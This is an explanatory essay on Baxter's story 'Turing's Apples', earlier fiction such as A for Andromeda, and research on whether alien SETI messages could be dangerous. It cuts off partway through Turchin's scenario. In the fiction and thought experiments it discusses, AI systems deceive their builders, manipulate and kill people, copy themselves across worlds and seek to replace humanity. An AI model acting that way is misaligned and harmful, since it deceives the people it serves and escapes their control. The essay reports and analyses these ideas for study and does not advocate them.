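# Stephen Baxter's "Turing's Apples" and the danger of alien messages

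## Alien messages that tell humans what to build, 1961 to 2006

"Turing's Apples" (2008) is a short story by the British science fiction writer Stephen Baxter in which people follow instructions in a radio message from the stars and build an autonomous machine mind on the Moon. The premise matters outside fiction because astronomers listen for such messages, while most of the worry about contact with aliens has been about the signals that humans send. The idea was nearly fifty years old when Baxter used it.

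### Beacons and messages

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) uses telescopes to look for radio or light signals that nature is unlikely to produce. It began in 1960 with Project Ozma, a radio search by the American astronomer Frank Drake. In *The Risks Connected with Possibility of Finding Alien AI Code During SETI*, Alexey Turchin puts the number of stars checked at two in the 1960s, about a hundred in the 1970s and nearly 5,000 in the 1990s, with millions projected for the 2010s. Turchin adds that such a check is not thorough enough to rule out a technological civilisation around the star.

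A search could find either a beacon or a signal with content. A beacon is a steady tone that shows only that a transmitter exists, and it cannot hurt anyone. To put content into a radio wave, the sender has to modulate it, varying its strength, frequency or timing in a pattern that the receiver can turn back into symbols. Michael Garrett, director of the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics, says in Keith Cooper's *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse* (2026) that the impact of a detection depends a great deal on whether the signal carries information.

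The line between the two depends partly on equipment. The Wow! signal, which the Big Ear telescope in Ohio recorded in 1977, had no detectable content. Cooper notes that if it was artificial, it may have come from so far away that the telescope picked up its energy but not its modulation. Radio searches also lose content by design. In a 2003 Space.com article, which NBC News Clone's *Keeping watch for interstellar viruses* retells, Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute pointed out that they average the incoming signal over seconds or minutes, which smooths out any fast modulation. Searches for laser flashes lose less. So astronomers would probably find a radio signal first and read it only after someone had recorded it bit by bit with a better instrument, which would leave time to think about what to do with the contents.

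### A for Andromeda

Project Ozma inspired *A for Andromeda*, a television serial that the BBC broadcast in seven parts in the autumn of 1961. The British astronomer Fred Hoyle supplied the premise and the science, and John Elliot of the BBC's script department wrote the characters and dialogue. A novel under both names, mostly Elliot's work, followed in February 1962. The BBC later junked its copies of the serial, and only one episode survives nearly whole.

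The story takes place around 1970. A new British radio telescope at Bouldershaw Fell picks up a complex signal from the direction of Andromeda, and John Fleming, one of the scientists who designed the telescope, sees that it is in binary code. The message contains the design for an immensely powerful computer, a program to run on it, and data for the program to use (Nicoll, 2018, *Static Connection*).

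The senders described a computer as well as sending the program because they could not have written software for a machine they knew nothing about. Accounts differ on where they live. Time's review of the novel gives a distance of a thousand million million miles, about 170 light years, while SF Encyclopedia's *A for Andromeda* places the source of the serial's signal in the Andromeda Galaxy, some 2.5 million light years away. At either distance, the senders transmitted long before anyone on Earth had built an electronic computer.

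The British government builds the computer at Thorness, a military research station in Scotland. The computer starts with physics that holds everywhere. According to the review column *Books* in Caltech's magazine *Engineering and Science*, it prints out the relative spacings of the hydrogen atom's energy levels. When the operators feed these figures back in, it goes on to the structure of carbon and then of proteins, and so learns what its builders are made of.

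A biologist, Madeleine Dawnay, joins the team and follows the computer's instructions for making living cells, then a one-eyed creature that the staff call Cyclops. Fleming grows alarmed, but nobody listens. Christine, a young assistant, falls under the machine's influence, grasps two electrical terminals built into it and dies of the shock. The computer then issues instructions for making a human embryo, which grows rapidly into a woman who looks like Christine. The scientists name her Andromeda. She speaks for the computer and obeys it.

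The machine now begins to prove useful. In the novel, Britain is a faded power that depends on the United States for its defence, and a hostile state is flying orbital missiles over its territory. Andromeda designs a working interceptor. She also produces an enzyme that heals injured tissue, and the government sells the rights to an international cartel called Intel. The military takes over the project, and Fleming loses his access to the computer. According to Nicoll, Andromeda openly tells Fleming that the plan is to replace humanity with the computer's creator. She sees no reason to hide it, because the computer has already judged that humanity lost when it built the machine.

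In the end Fleming gets into the computer room and wrecks the machine with an axe. Andromeda, free of its control, burns the only copies of the message, which nobody can record again because the transmission from space has stopped. Soldiers chase the two of them to an offshore island, where Andromeda falls into a pool in a cave and apparently drowns, and Fleming is taken back to Thorness as a prisoner. According to Skulls in the Stars' *The Andromeda Anthology, by Fred Hoyle and John Elliot* (2025), the novel ends in much the same way, with Fleming persuading Andromeda to help destroy the computer and its plans. In the sequel, *The Andromeda Breakthrough* (1962), a Middle Eastern state has obtained the plans through espionage and built a second computer, and the first may already have set off a worldwide weather disaster before Fleming reached it.

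Skulls in the Stars describes the story as a retelling of the Trojan Horse. The comparison is a good one, except that Hoyle's scientists have to build the horse themselves. The computer depends on people for almost everything, at least until it has Andromeda. Some of its methods are melodramatic, especially the hypnotic terminals, and the plot would work without them. People keep the machine running because of the missile and the enzyme. Ministers might have listened to Fleming on the day they switched it on, but they can't once the country depends on it for defence.

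### Moravec, Lem and Sagan

Hoyle's computer works for a creator who wants the Earth. The roboticist Hans Moravec described a different danger in *Mind Children* (1988), a book on the future of machine intelligence. In Turchin's summary, people download an artificially intelligent program from a SETI signal because it promises them new opportunities. The program deceives them, makes millions of copies of itself and destroys them, then uses the planet's resources to send copies to other worlds, where the cycle repeats. Turchin, who calls any scheme of this kind a SETI attack, compares it to a virus or a digger wasp, an insect that feeds its young on captured prey. The cycle doesn't require the original senders to want the Earth, or even to be alive still.

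The scheme depends on the fact that a copy of a program is the program itself, and needs only a computer to run. Edge's *Interstellar Viruses* quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, making a similar point in 1970, when he said that there is one area in which you can send "the cat itself" and not just a picture of it. Moravec's version therefore requires less of its hosts than *A for Andromeda* does. They only have to run the code, which can do everything else itself.

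In Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice* (1968), scientists never find out what an alien message means. Cooper writes that the book touches on instructions for making dangerous substances, but Lem leaves the signal's purpose open, and Cooper thinks a real message could well turn out the same way. If so, most of the danger would disappear, because nobody can build from a design they can't read. Partial understanding would be more of a problem, because people can follow instructions without knowing what the result is for.

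In Carl Sagan's *Contact* (1985), governments build a machine from an alien blueprint without knowing its function, and some people fear it is a weapon. The machine carries a small crew across the galaxy to meet the senders and brings them home. Sagan, an astronomer and a leading advocate of SETI, believed that any species old enough to spend large amounts of energy on signalling must have become peaceful. Turchin reports a different argument from the novel's characters, that aliens who wanted to destroy life on Earth would have simpler ways to do it. This is persuasive if the aliens can travel, but if they cannot, or if the journey would take them a million years, a message may be their only way to reach Earth. Before they switch the machine on, Sagan's builders know no more about the intentions behind it than the staff at Thorness knew about those behind their own machine.

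### Carrigan and the impenetrable firewall

Richard Carrigan, a physicist at the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory in Illinois, brought the idea from fiction into the research literature. He had already used it in *The Siren Stars*, a story written with Nancy Carrigan that the magazine *Analog* serialised in 1970 (Centauri Dreams, *The Ultimate SETI Signal*, 2006). In *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004), Carrigan noted that scientists already treat biological contamination from space as a remote but real possibility, and reasoned that a signal might also contain something harmful. He therefore wanted SETI signals "decontaminated", meaning checked or isolated so that people could study them without harm.

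One reason for concern was how SETI then handled its data. The SETI League explains that since 1999 the SETI@home project had been sending recordings from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to millions of personal computers, whose owners lent their spare processing time. A harmful signal would have gone straight into people's homes. Carrigan's second paper, *Do Potential SETI Signals Need to Be Decontaminated?* (2006), added an argument about message size. In a passage that Centauri Dreams quotes, he wrote that a sender can transmit very large messages cheaply, even with present technology, and that a message can easily be so large that its underlying intent "would not be apparent". Recipients may therefore be unable to read the whole message before deciding whether to trust it.

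Carrigan did not think the existing rules helped either. SETI researchers had agreed on a procedure for announcing a detection, but he told Space.com in 2003 that its main purpose was to avoid the embarrassment of announcing one too early. He thought a better model was the quarantine that planners had discussed for material brought back from Mars. The precautions could vary with the message. According to NBC News Clone, Carrigan was fairly relaxed about a beacon that repeated less than a hundred kilobytes every ten seconds or so, but he warned that even a beacon might point to a larger message in another waveband.

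Programmers objected that computers keep data and programs apart, so a recorded signal would just sit in memory as data. They also argued that the code a given computer runs is so peculiar to that computer that nobody could write a virus for it without having studied it. The abstract of Carrigan's 2004 paper describes the argument as the claim that the oddities of terrestrial computers form an "impenetrable firewall".

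Marcus Leech quantified the objection in *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*. One common way to make a computer run hostile data is to send more of it than a program has left room for. The surplus overwrites neighbouring memory, including the address at which the program is due to resume. If the attacker puts the right address there, the computer executes the hostile data. Human hackers manage this because they can read the program beforehand or probe the machine and watch how it reacts. An alien sender can do neither and has to guess. Leech assumed the aliens would guess several things correctly, among them binary logic and the eight-bit byte, and still put the chance of hitting the right memory layout and address at about one in 10<sup>17</sup> per attempt. Requiring the message to also carry a working virus that could spread to other computers lowered the chance to about one in 10<sup>2008</sup>.

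The inputs are rough guesses, as Leech more or less admits, but the exponent is so large that they could be wrong by many orders of magnitude without making the virus plausible. Turchin points to a type of attack reported in 2016 that breaks out of its own region of memory by flipping bits in the hardware. This weakens the programmers' first point but not their second, because whoever designs such an attack has to know the hardware. A reader commenting under the Centauri Dreams article goes further, arguing that if a signal did work as a computer virus, that would be strong evidence that it had not come from the stars.

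Carrigan's better answer was that a message could do harm without breaking in. According to Turchin, Carrigan suggested in the 2006 paper that a signal could contain bait attractive enough to make people build a dangerous device from the sender's designs. Three years earlier, he had similarly told Space.com that a signal would need some kind of advertisement to win a host's help. He also expected a long message to arrive compressed, with instructions for unpacking it. Anyone who wanted to read it would first have to carry out a procedure the sender had written.

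In *A for Andromeda*, the message tells humans how to build the computer that will run it. Leech's figures don't apply to this case, because the sender supplies the computer's design. They estimate how hard it is to guess the design of a computer that already exists. Carrigan never quite gave up the idea that an alien virus could infect computers without human help. Turchin, who takes the danger of alien messages more seriously than most, finds that implausible but thinks human help would be easy to get.

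Bait also makes quarantine harder. The same reader of Centauri Dreams granted that an alien program on one isolated machine poses little direct threat, but expected that a published signal would soon be running on computers all over the world. Cooper notes that SETI's declaration of principles urges discoverers to make everything they receive available to everyone. Fleming had an easier task because he had only one computer to smash and one safe to empty, but someone else still had a copy.

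## The story of 2008 and what it shares with A for Andromeda

"Turing's Apples" first appeared in December 2008 in *Eclipse Two*, Jonathan Strahan's anthology of new science fiction and fantasy. The following year, Strahan and Gardner Dozois each reprinted it in their collections of the best short fiction of 2008. Dozois put it first among the thirty stories in Macmillan's *The Year's Best Science Fiction*. Author Wars' *Turing's Apples*, a catalogue of the story's editions, also lists an audio version and a nomination for best novelette in *Locus* magazine's annual readers' poll. In 2016 Baxter included the story in his collection *Obelisk*, published by Hachette.

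### The brothers and the signal

The story takes place well into the twenty-first century and follows two brothers. In his review of the anthology *Eclipse Two*, Steven Silver describes the younger brother, who narrates, as a family man with a fairly successful career who still feels overshadowed by the elder, Wilson. Wilson belongs to a SETI team with an antenna on the far side of the Moon, where 3,500 kilometres of rock block out the Earth's radio noise.

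The antenna picks up a one-second message that repeats once a year. Visions of Paradise's review *Eclipse Two* compares it to the beam of a rotating lighthouse and places the source six thousand light years away, near the core of the galaxy. The core is in roughly the same part of the sky but more than four times as far away. Six thousand light years is about the distance to the Eagle Nebula, a cloud of gas and young stars that Centauri Dreams' *The Poetry of SETI* (2010) places in the direction of the signal.

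That one second contains more data than the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The encyclopaedia's text alone would fill a few hundred megabytes, so the signal is thousands of times larger than the hundred-kilobyte beacon that Carrigan wasn't very worried about.

Wilson's team finds that the message is far more intricate than any human language. "They're smarter than us," the narrator says, and Wilson agrees. The scientists call the senders Eaglets and don't know what they look like, or even whether they have bodies. They learn that the Eaglets' cultural records go back a million years, perhaps ten times as long as humans have existed. But the Eaglets think of themselves as young, and are in awe of older species they have glimpsed near the centre of the galaxy.

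The message has many layers and includes instructions. According to the astronomer Andrew Fraknoi's summary in *A Selection of Science Fiction Stories with Reasonable Science* (2026), these eventually lead people to build an autonomous artificial intelligence on the Moon, which starts to convert the Moon into a time capsule in the form of a black hole. Silver puts Wilson at the centre of the trouble. As the work goes on, Wilson seems to care more about what pure research can achieve than about where it leads or whether it is good for humanity. Gizmodo's *Visions That Are Only Dangerous In Their Afterimage* lists "crazed terrorists" among the story's ingredients, along with data-mining and sibling rivalry.

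Physicists think that a black hole holds as much information as anything of its size can, and that the amount grows with its surface area. A black hole with the mass of the Moon would be about a fifth of a millimetre across and, by the standard formula, would hold roughly 10<sup>62</sup> bits. Stephen Hawking argued in 1974 that black holes slowly evaporate by giving off radiation, but larger ones take longer, and one with the Moon's mass would last something like 10<sup>45</sup> years. The universe is only about 10<sup>10</sup> years old. Records kept in a black hole would be hard to retrieve, because nothing that falls in can simply come back out. Many physicists believe that the radiation carries the information away, but so thoroughly scrambled that nobody knows how to read it.

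The publisher's description of *Eclipse Two*, which Risingshadow's *Eclipse Two* page reproduces, calls Baxter's story a tale of "impermanence and memory". The capsule fits that description well, since a species with a million years of records would have good reason to worry about what happens to them.

The title presumably alludes to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who showed in 1936 that one machine can do the work of any other computing machine if it has the right program. Turing died of cyanide poisoning in 1954, with a half-eaten apple beside his bed. If so, the apples are the instructions, which can do harm only if people find them attractive enough to accept.

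### Hoyle's machine and Baxter's

Paul Gilster, who writes Centauri Dreams, found the story "a bit reminiscent" of *A for Andromeda*, because in both a signal contains instructions for building something that may threaten humanity. The senders in both stories are also too far away to do anything on Earth or the Moon themselves, so they depend on whoever receives the message to build a machine for them. The builders understand what they are building only partly, at best.

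Everything in Hoyle's message serves the one scheme, whereas Baxter's also contains the history of a civilisation, so people have a legitimate reason to keep reading it even if they don't intend to build anything. A government that banned work on Baxter's message would have to give up the only knowledge anyone has of another intelligent species, whereas banning work on Hoyle's would mean giving up a computer.

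The builders' motives differ too. The British government keeps Hoyle's computer running for the missile and the enzyme, although the scientist, Fleming, wants to stop. In "Turing's Apples" it is the scientist, Wilson, who wants to go on. James Trimarco, reviewing the anthology in Strange Horizons, describes Wilson as a cold-hearted researcher of a kind that science fiction has used since *Frankenstein*. Baxter gives the ordinary human attachments to the narrator, and Silver thinks this contrast emphasizes Wilson's inhumanity.

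This affects Carrigan's argument about bait. Wilson's curiosity about what the message will do is enough to tempt him, without a missile or an enzyme. A sender thousands of light years away can't know whether the receivers need missiles or medicines, but it can fairly safely assume that anyone who builds a radio telescope is curious.

Hoyle's machine means to replace humanity, while Baxter's uses the Moon to make a time capsule. In this respect Baxter's is closer to Moravec's self-copying program, which uses worlds to make more copies of itself. A time capsule is a less alarming result than more copies.

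Baxter's machine would also be harder to stop. Fleming needed only an axe to destroy the computer, and nobody could record the message again once Andromeda had burnt it. The Eaglets' signal repeats every year. If a government wiped every recording, anyone with a good enough antenna could collect the message again within twelve months, so a decision to leave it alone would have to hold for as long as the transmitter kept working. The machine is also autonomous, so people can't stop it by refusing to help once it is running. Being on the Moon, some 380,000 kilometres away, partly quarantines it from the Earth, whether or not the builders intended that. But it also gives the machine a large supply of raw material, with very few people nearby to interfere.

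### Influence and originality

These parallels don't show that Baxter took the idea from Hoyle, since by 2008 he could have found it in Moravec's book or in Carrigan's papers. He knew the subject well. *Imaging the Alien* (Baxter, 2009) surveyed SETI in science fiction for working scientists, and suggested that the more thoughtful stories could serve as a "bank of thought experiments" for SETI policy. Baxter told *Lightspeed* that he had written academic papers for SETI conferences. By late 2010 he belonged to a SETI task group, according to his interview in the British Science Fiction Association's *Vector* (2011). He very probably knew *A for Andromeda*, but he would have known many of its successors as well.

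Baxter's account of how he works also makes a single source unlikely. In the *Vector* interview he said that he lets ideas accumulate and interact until something germinates. His example was "Last Contact", another of his stories about alien signals, which combined an idea from cosmology with a strange sort of message and centred on the relationship between a mother and daughter. "Turing's Apples" is built in a similar way around two brothers.

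The ending has a precedent in Baxter's novel *Moonseed* (1998). According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Baxter, Stephen*, alien nanotechnology (molecular-scale machinery) devours the Earth in that novel while survivors escape to the Moon. The Moon's fate in "Turing's Apples" is closer to this than to anything that happens at Thorness. Baxter returned to the theme in *Creation Node* (2023), in which people find a huge artificial structure at the edge of the solar system with a message from the heart of the galaxy, and may fatally mishandle it.

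Reviewers disagreed about the story's originality. Speculiction's *Review of Eclipse Two ed. by Jonathan Strahan* (2014) called it "unoriginal" and pointed to the radio signals, supercomputers and lunar antennas of older science fiction, as well as the even older device of quarrelling brothers. The reviewer was sure of having read the story before but could not say where, yet found it readable and the ending both sappy and full of wonder. Gizmodo's reviewer praised its "really unique spin" on first contact and called the story probably the best thing in the book.

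Speculiction is right about the ingredients, nearly all of which were available by the 1960s. Baxter's main addition is scale. Trimarco thought the story was probably the purest science fiction in the anthology. He admired the "lonesome majesty" Baxter gives to very long stretches of time, and wondered whether anyone else in the genre did this better. He compared it with Ted Chiang's "Exhalation", a story in the same volume about a mechanical scientist who dissects his own brain. Baxter's millennia felt longer to him, perhaps because Chiang's scientist learns what is happening to his world, while Baxter's humans see only a fragment. Hoyle's characters, by contrast, find out exactly what the machine is for, because Andromeda tells them.

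Reviewers were less impressed by the characters. Visions of Paradise praised the passage about the Eaglets' history but called personal relationships Baxter's weakness, though it said the brothers' rivalry did not get in the way of the ideas. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction similarly says that some of his early novels turn flat when they focus on individual people. Goodreads reviewers of Dozois's anthology *The Year's Best Science Fiction* were divided. One enjoyed the rivalry and found the conclusion poignant but wanted more emotional force, another thought that description and world-building had buried the story, and a third called the central premise "laughably absurd".

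### Senders who mean no harm

Gizmodo's reviewer also noticed that the aliens in the story "aren't actually interested in communicating with us, as such." The details of the signal support this. If it has travelled six thousand light years, it left before anyone on Earth had invented writing, so the Eaglets can't have written it for humans. An answer would take another six thousand years to reach them. The beam isn't aimed specifically at Earth, either. It works like a lighthouse that turns once a year and shines on each place for one second, so it passes over more than thirty million other places before it returns.

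Senders like these are hard to call hostile in the way that Hoyle's are, because they have never heard of the people they harm. Other stories on Fraknoi's reading list show that the harm a message does may not match what its sender intended. In Charles Stross's "MAXO Signals" (2005), a puzzling series of signals turns out to be the interstellar equivalent of an email fraud, meant to cheat whoever answers. In Robert Sawyer's "Flashes", an advanced civilisation sends an encyclopaedia whose knowledge brings depression, violence and suicide to Earth. The encyclopaedia does far more damage than most frauds, though its senders may have thought they were being generous.

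The Eaglets are not quite as innocent as the sender of an encyclopaedia, which leaves its readers to decide what to do with the contents. They send instructions for a machine that uses a whole world as its material, and they presumably expect somebody to follow them. They don't know whether the builders can spare that world, or whether anybody lives on it. "Reckless" is probably a fairer word for this than "hostile", but the distinction hardly matters to the people who have to decide whether to run the instructions. The message is hostile information in the practical sense that it can harm those who act on it, whatever its sender intended.

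The harm is also hard to measure. A black hole with the mass of the Moon, in the Moon's orbit, would pull on the Earth exactly as the Moon does, so the tides would continue much as before. People would lose the Moon, along with the antenna that found the signal and any settlement that had grown up around it. The Eaglets are so old that they might see it as a favour to turn a dead world into a record that will outlast the stars.

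The Eaglets may well be peaceful and still send instructions that lead their readers to lose a moon, so Sagan's belief in peaceful senders is not reassuring here.

In one way, though, an indifferent sender should be easier to deal with than a malicious one. A malicious sender may hide a message's purpose from any inspection its readers can think of. The Eaglets have no obvious reason to hide anything, so someone who worked through their instructions patiently enough might find the black hole in the design before the first machine was running. But they would have to read the message properly, and its structure is too complex for the software Wilson's team uses to measure it.

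## How the scientists in the story analyse the signal

Wilson's team measures the Eaglets' message with Shannon entropy, which the American mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 as part of information theory. Scientists can calculate it for a string of symbols without knowing what the symbols mean, so it is one of the few analyses they could run on an alien message straight away.

### Entropy and order

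Entropy is the average uncertainty about the next symbol in a sequence. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. If all 26 letters were equally common, each would carry log<sub>2</sub> 26, or 4.7 bits. Letters in English text carry less because some, such as E, are more common than others, such as Q, which makes the next letter easier to guess.

Knowing the earlier letters reduces the uncertainty further. The conditional entropy of order n is the average uncertainty that remains for a reader who has already seen the n − 1 symbols before. Smith (2013), in *Complexity in Animal Communication*, gives a formula equivalent to this one:

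H<sub>n</sub> = −Σ p(b, j) log<sub>2</sub> p(j | b)

Here b is a block of n − 1 symbols and j is the symbol that follows it. The probability of finding the two together is p(b, j), and p(j | b) is the probability of j once b has appeared. The sum runs over every combination of b and j that occurs.

In a long text that runs ABABAB, A and B each make up half the letters, so the first-order entropy is 1 bit per letter, the same as for a coin toss. But B always follows A and A always follows B, so both conditional probabilities are 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the second-order entropy is 0 bits. A record of real coin tosses would have 1 bit per symbol at first order and at every higher order.

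For English letters, Shannon estimated 4.14 bits at first order, 3.56 at second and 3.30 at third. The figure keeps falling as long as letters further back help predict the next one. Researchers say a language reaches ninth order if the symbol eight places back still helps and earlier ones don't.

### Dolphins and humans

In a passage that Centauri Dreams quotes, Wilson explains the method to his brother using pairs and triples of letters, such as U following Q and G following I and N. He says dolphins reach third or fourth order and humans eighth or ninth. The Eaglets' signal is around thirtieth order, and Wilson compares it to English with quadruple negatives, overlapping clauses and changes of tense.

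These figures come from real research. In 1995 Laurance Doyle of the SETI Institute began helping Brenda McCowan and Sean Hanser, of the University of California, Davis, to classify the whistles of captive bottlenose dolphins. *Look who's talking*, a magazine article about their work from the early 2000s, gives the same orders for dolphins and humans as Wilson does. It also describes hypothetical aliens of 30th order, whose language is full of nested clauses, complicated tenses and quadruple negatives. Baxter very probably knew the article. The scientists' own paper, *Information Theory Applied to Animal Communication Systems* (Hanser, Doyle and colleagues, 2004), matches the story less closely. It puts dolphins at second and probably third order and speculates about aliens of order fifty.

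The dolphin figure rests on very little data. McCowan et al. (1999), in *Quantitative tools for comparing animal communication systems*, called their sample preliminary and said that the higher orders would need more data. According to Smith, the sample contained 493 whistles of 27 types, and the entropy fell from 1.92 bits at first order to 1.15 at second and 0.56 at third. A steep drop like this could mean that each whistle depends heavily on the ones before it, but Smith warns that it may show only that the sample is too small. The 27 types can form 729 different pairs and 19,683 different triples, and Smith counts only 346 pairs in the sample. Nearly all the possible triples could not have appeared, so the few that did would look like the result of a rule.

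Ferrer-i-Cancho and McCowan (2012), in *The span of correlations in dolphin whistle sequences*, reanalysed the 1999 recordings using a stricter test. They shuffled the whistles of each of 17 dolphins ten million times and checked whether the real sequences showed stronger links than the shuffled ones. With one way of shuffling, they found significant links as far back as the second previous whistle. With another, they found links as far back as the fourth, though only three of the ten dolphins with enough data showed a link at that distance. These links don't establish how many earlier whistles each whistle directly depends on, because each might depend only on the one just before it and still be indirectly linked to earlier ones. The sequences were also short, averaging a little over three whistles.

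Hanser said in *Look who's talking* that a test for sixth-order structure would need thousands of hours of recordings. Newer collections are still far smaller. *Burrunan babble*, a study of an endangered Australian dolphin, found 3,401 whistles in less than 21 hours of recordings from 2016 to 2023. Dolphin whistles have some sequential structure, but nobody knows how high an order it reaches.

The human figure has a different problem, because Wilson explains the method with letters but then quotes the figure for words. Hanser and colleagues give eighth or ninth order for words, and say that this corresponds to 30th to 40th order for letters. The Eaglets' message, at order 30, is about as complex as English if its units are something like letters, but has more than three times the order of English if they are something like words.

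To choose between the two, the team would have to find out what the Eaglets' basic units are. Doyle's group uses Zipf's law for this. In human languages, plotting each word's frequency against its rank on logarithmic scales gives nearly a straight line with a slope of −1. Single dots and dashes of Morse code give a nearly flat line, but groups of about four, roughly the length of a letter, give a slope close to −1. In *Look who's talking*, Doyle says that such a slope can't occur by chance. He is more cautious in his paper with Hanser, where they note that throws of one, two, three and four dice, plotted together, also approach this slope.

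Even counted in words, the dependencies in human language extend past eight or nine. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used four language models to predict each piece of a text from everything before it. The better the prediction, the fewer bits it takes to record what came next, and the average number of bits is an upper bound on the conditional entropy. Shannon had thought that the entropy levelled off after about 100 characters. On ordinary web pages, Scheibner and colleagues found it still falling at around 10,000, though poems seemed to reach a plateau. Part of the effect may be that a text tends to stay on one subject, which becomes clearer as one reads more. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) likewise reports that long documents have similar structure at scales from short to very long.

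By this measure English has an order in the thousands, and the Eaglets' thirty would be unremarkable. The old figure of eight or nine mostly reflected how far back anyone could measure.

### Measuring an order of thirty

The direct way to estimate the entropy at order n is to count how often each sequence of n symbols occurs. With 26 symbols there are about 3.1 × 10<sup>8</sup> possible sequences of length six, 5.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> of length nine and 2.8 × 10<sup>42</sup> of length thirty. The Eaglets' signal contains more than an encyclopaedia, so suppose it has 300 million characters. Each possible sequence of six would then occur about once on average, which is already too few for a reliable estimate.

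Real languages use only a small share of the possible sequences, which extends the limit by a few letters, but not to thirty. Even if each symbol carried only one bit on average, there would be about a billion common sequences of length thirty, more than three times as many as the message has room for.

Software that counts past the limit gives a wrong answer. When the sequences are so long that each occurs only once, each is followed by only one symbol, so the program calculates that the next symbol is certain. Random text would produce the same result. Hanser and colleagues warn that too small a sample tends to make a signal look more complex than it is. Wilson says that the signal "breaks our assessment routines", and running out of data would do that. A careful team would run the same program on a shuffled copy of the message. If the copy also scored thirty, the score would not be evidence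 that the message is complex.

The signal repeats the same symbols every year, which would help the team correct errors in reception but give them nothing new to analyse. Centauri Dreams' *Is Energy a Key to Interstellar Communication?* (2013) considers a receiver that gets one bit in a thousand wrong. Combining five copies cuts the errors to one in 100 million bits, and combining seven cuts them to one in 28 billion. With such a receiver, the team would probably have a perfect copy of a 300-megabyte message, which has 2.4 billion bits, after seven years.

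Today the team could also train a language model on the message. Unlike counting, a model can make predictions about sequences it has never seen. But the message would be a small training set. Scheibner and colleagues note that Meta trained one of their four models on up to nine trillion tokens, which are chunks of text averaging four or five characters.

### Compression, meaning and intent

A high entropy order would be odd in a message that has to fit into one second, because an efficient sender would compress it. Compression removes whatever a reader could have predicted, so well-compressed data look random, with the same high entropy at every order, until someone unpacks them. Good encryption has the same effect. If Wilson's team finds structure at order thirty, either the Eaglets left it in to help their readers or the team has already unpacked the message.

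Entropy analysis is better at ruling out natural sources. In *Listening for Extraterrestrial Blah Blah* (Nautilus, 2016), Doyle describes applying it to the Vela pulsar, a collapsed star that emits regular radio pulses. The Zipf slope was about −0.3, far from that of a language, and each pulse was of little or no use in predicting the next.

Doyle also thinks that a signal of 20th order would show how complex its senders' thoughts are, and the narrator of "Turing's Apples" draws the same conclusion when he hears that the signal's order is thirty. But a simple process can produce a high order. For example, each result in a string of coin tosses could have a 90 per cent chance of copying the one 29 places earlier. Anyone who looked back 28 places or fewer would see pure chance, with an entropy of 1 bit per toss. Including the 29th place lowers the entropy to about half a bit. The string therefore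 has an order of thirty, though a few lines of code could produce it.

A signal can also have structure without being language. Justin Gregg of the Dolphin Communication Project says in *Dolphin Studies Could Reveal Secrets of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* that most scientists don't think dolphins have what linguists would call a language, although they have names for one another. Smith, who works with these methods, accepts that entropy on its own can only describe a signal. Instructions for a vaccine and for a poison could have the same entropy at every order. Wilson's team could measure the message perfectly and still have no idea that it would lead to the loss of the Moon.

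### The power of the transmitter

Carrigan argued that sending large messages takes few resources. He calculated that a 1-megawatt transmitter could send 10 kilobytes a second across 50 light years if both ends had a dish the size of the Arecibo telescope's, which was 305 metres across. Leech rejected Carrigan's argument about viruses but thought these calculations were beyond reasonable dispute.

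The Eaglets' signal needs much more power. It carries 300 megabytes in one second, which is 30,000 times Carrigan's data rate, over 6,000 light years, which is 120 times the distance. A radio beam spreads out as it travels, so the power that reaches a given dish falls with the square of the distance. Centauri Dreams applies this rule to a simple beacon with an Arecibo-class antenna, which needs 1 megawatt to reach a star 100 light years away and 100 megawatts to reach one at 1,000. For the Eaglets, the distance multiplies the power needed by 120<sup>2</sup>, or 14,400, and the data rate multiplies it by another 30,000. The signal would therefore need about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> watts, roughly twenty times what humanity uses.

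This estimate assumes the same dishes, wavelength and receiver noise as Carrigan's, and the same received energy for each bit. It also ignores the gas between the stars, which would smear out such a fast signal unless the receiver corrected for it. If the sender can use bigger dishes or take more time, the power drops quickly:

| Dishes at both ends | Time to send 300 megabytes | Transmitter power |
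|---|---|---|
| Arecibo-sized | 1 second | 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> watts |
| Ten times as wide | 1 second | 4 × 10<sup>10</sup> watts |
| Arecibo-sized | 1 year | 14 megawatts |
| Arecibo-sized | 76 years, at 1 bit a second | 180 kilowatts |
| Ten times as wide | 1 year | 1.4 kilowatts |

Making both dishes ten times as wide gives each a hundred times the area, which cuts the power needed by a factor of 10,000. The last arrangement needs less power than an electric kettle. The 76-year wait for the message is short compared with the six thousand years it has already been travelling.

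The lighthouse in the story implies a transmitting antenna much larger than Arecibo's. The beam turns once a year and passes each place in one second, so it has to be about 0.00001 degrees wide. Leech gives 0.007 degrees for an Arecibo-sized dish at Carrigan's wavelength of 3 centimetres, and a beam that wide would take ten minutes to pass. The Eaglets would need a dish about 600 times as wide as Arecibo's, or nearly 190 kilometres across. With such a narrow beam, a little over a gigawatt would be enough, about the output of one large power station. A civilisation with a million years of records could presumably manage that.

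It is harder to say whether 300 megabytes could hold the design of a machine mind. Centauri Dreams reports Carrigan's estimates that a desktop operating system takes up about 1 gigabyte and that the human genome contains only 0.05 gigabytes of effective information. The message could therefore hold the genome's information six times over. But a genome needs a living cell to read it, and the Eaglets have to get their readers to build the equivalent of that cell.

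## The debate on dangerous SETI messages, 2008 to 2026

Hoyle's aliens supply the equivalent of the cell by describing a computer along with the program. Alexey Turchin, a Russian researcher who studies threats to human survival, worked out in detail how a sender might do this. His article *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search* mentions "the current economic crisis of 2008-2010", which dates the first version to about 2008. It later appeared on LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in the dangers of artificial intelligence, and Turchin has revised it at least twice.

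### From pictures to a program

Turchin's message begins with a beacon that ordinary astronomers would notice, such as a star that blinks because structures around it open and close. Near the beacon, a weaker transmitter sends the message repeatedly so that receivers can correct errors. The message starts with pictures. Every line of a picture ends in the same long run of ones, so receivers can work out where to cut the signal and how to stack the lines. Some pictures show transistors, resistors and capacitors, each beside a symbol. Anyone who has built a radio telescope should recognise these parts. The sender then uses the symbols to draw the circuit of a simple computer, and finally sends the program.

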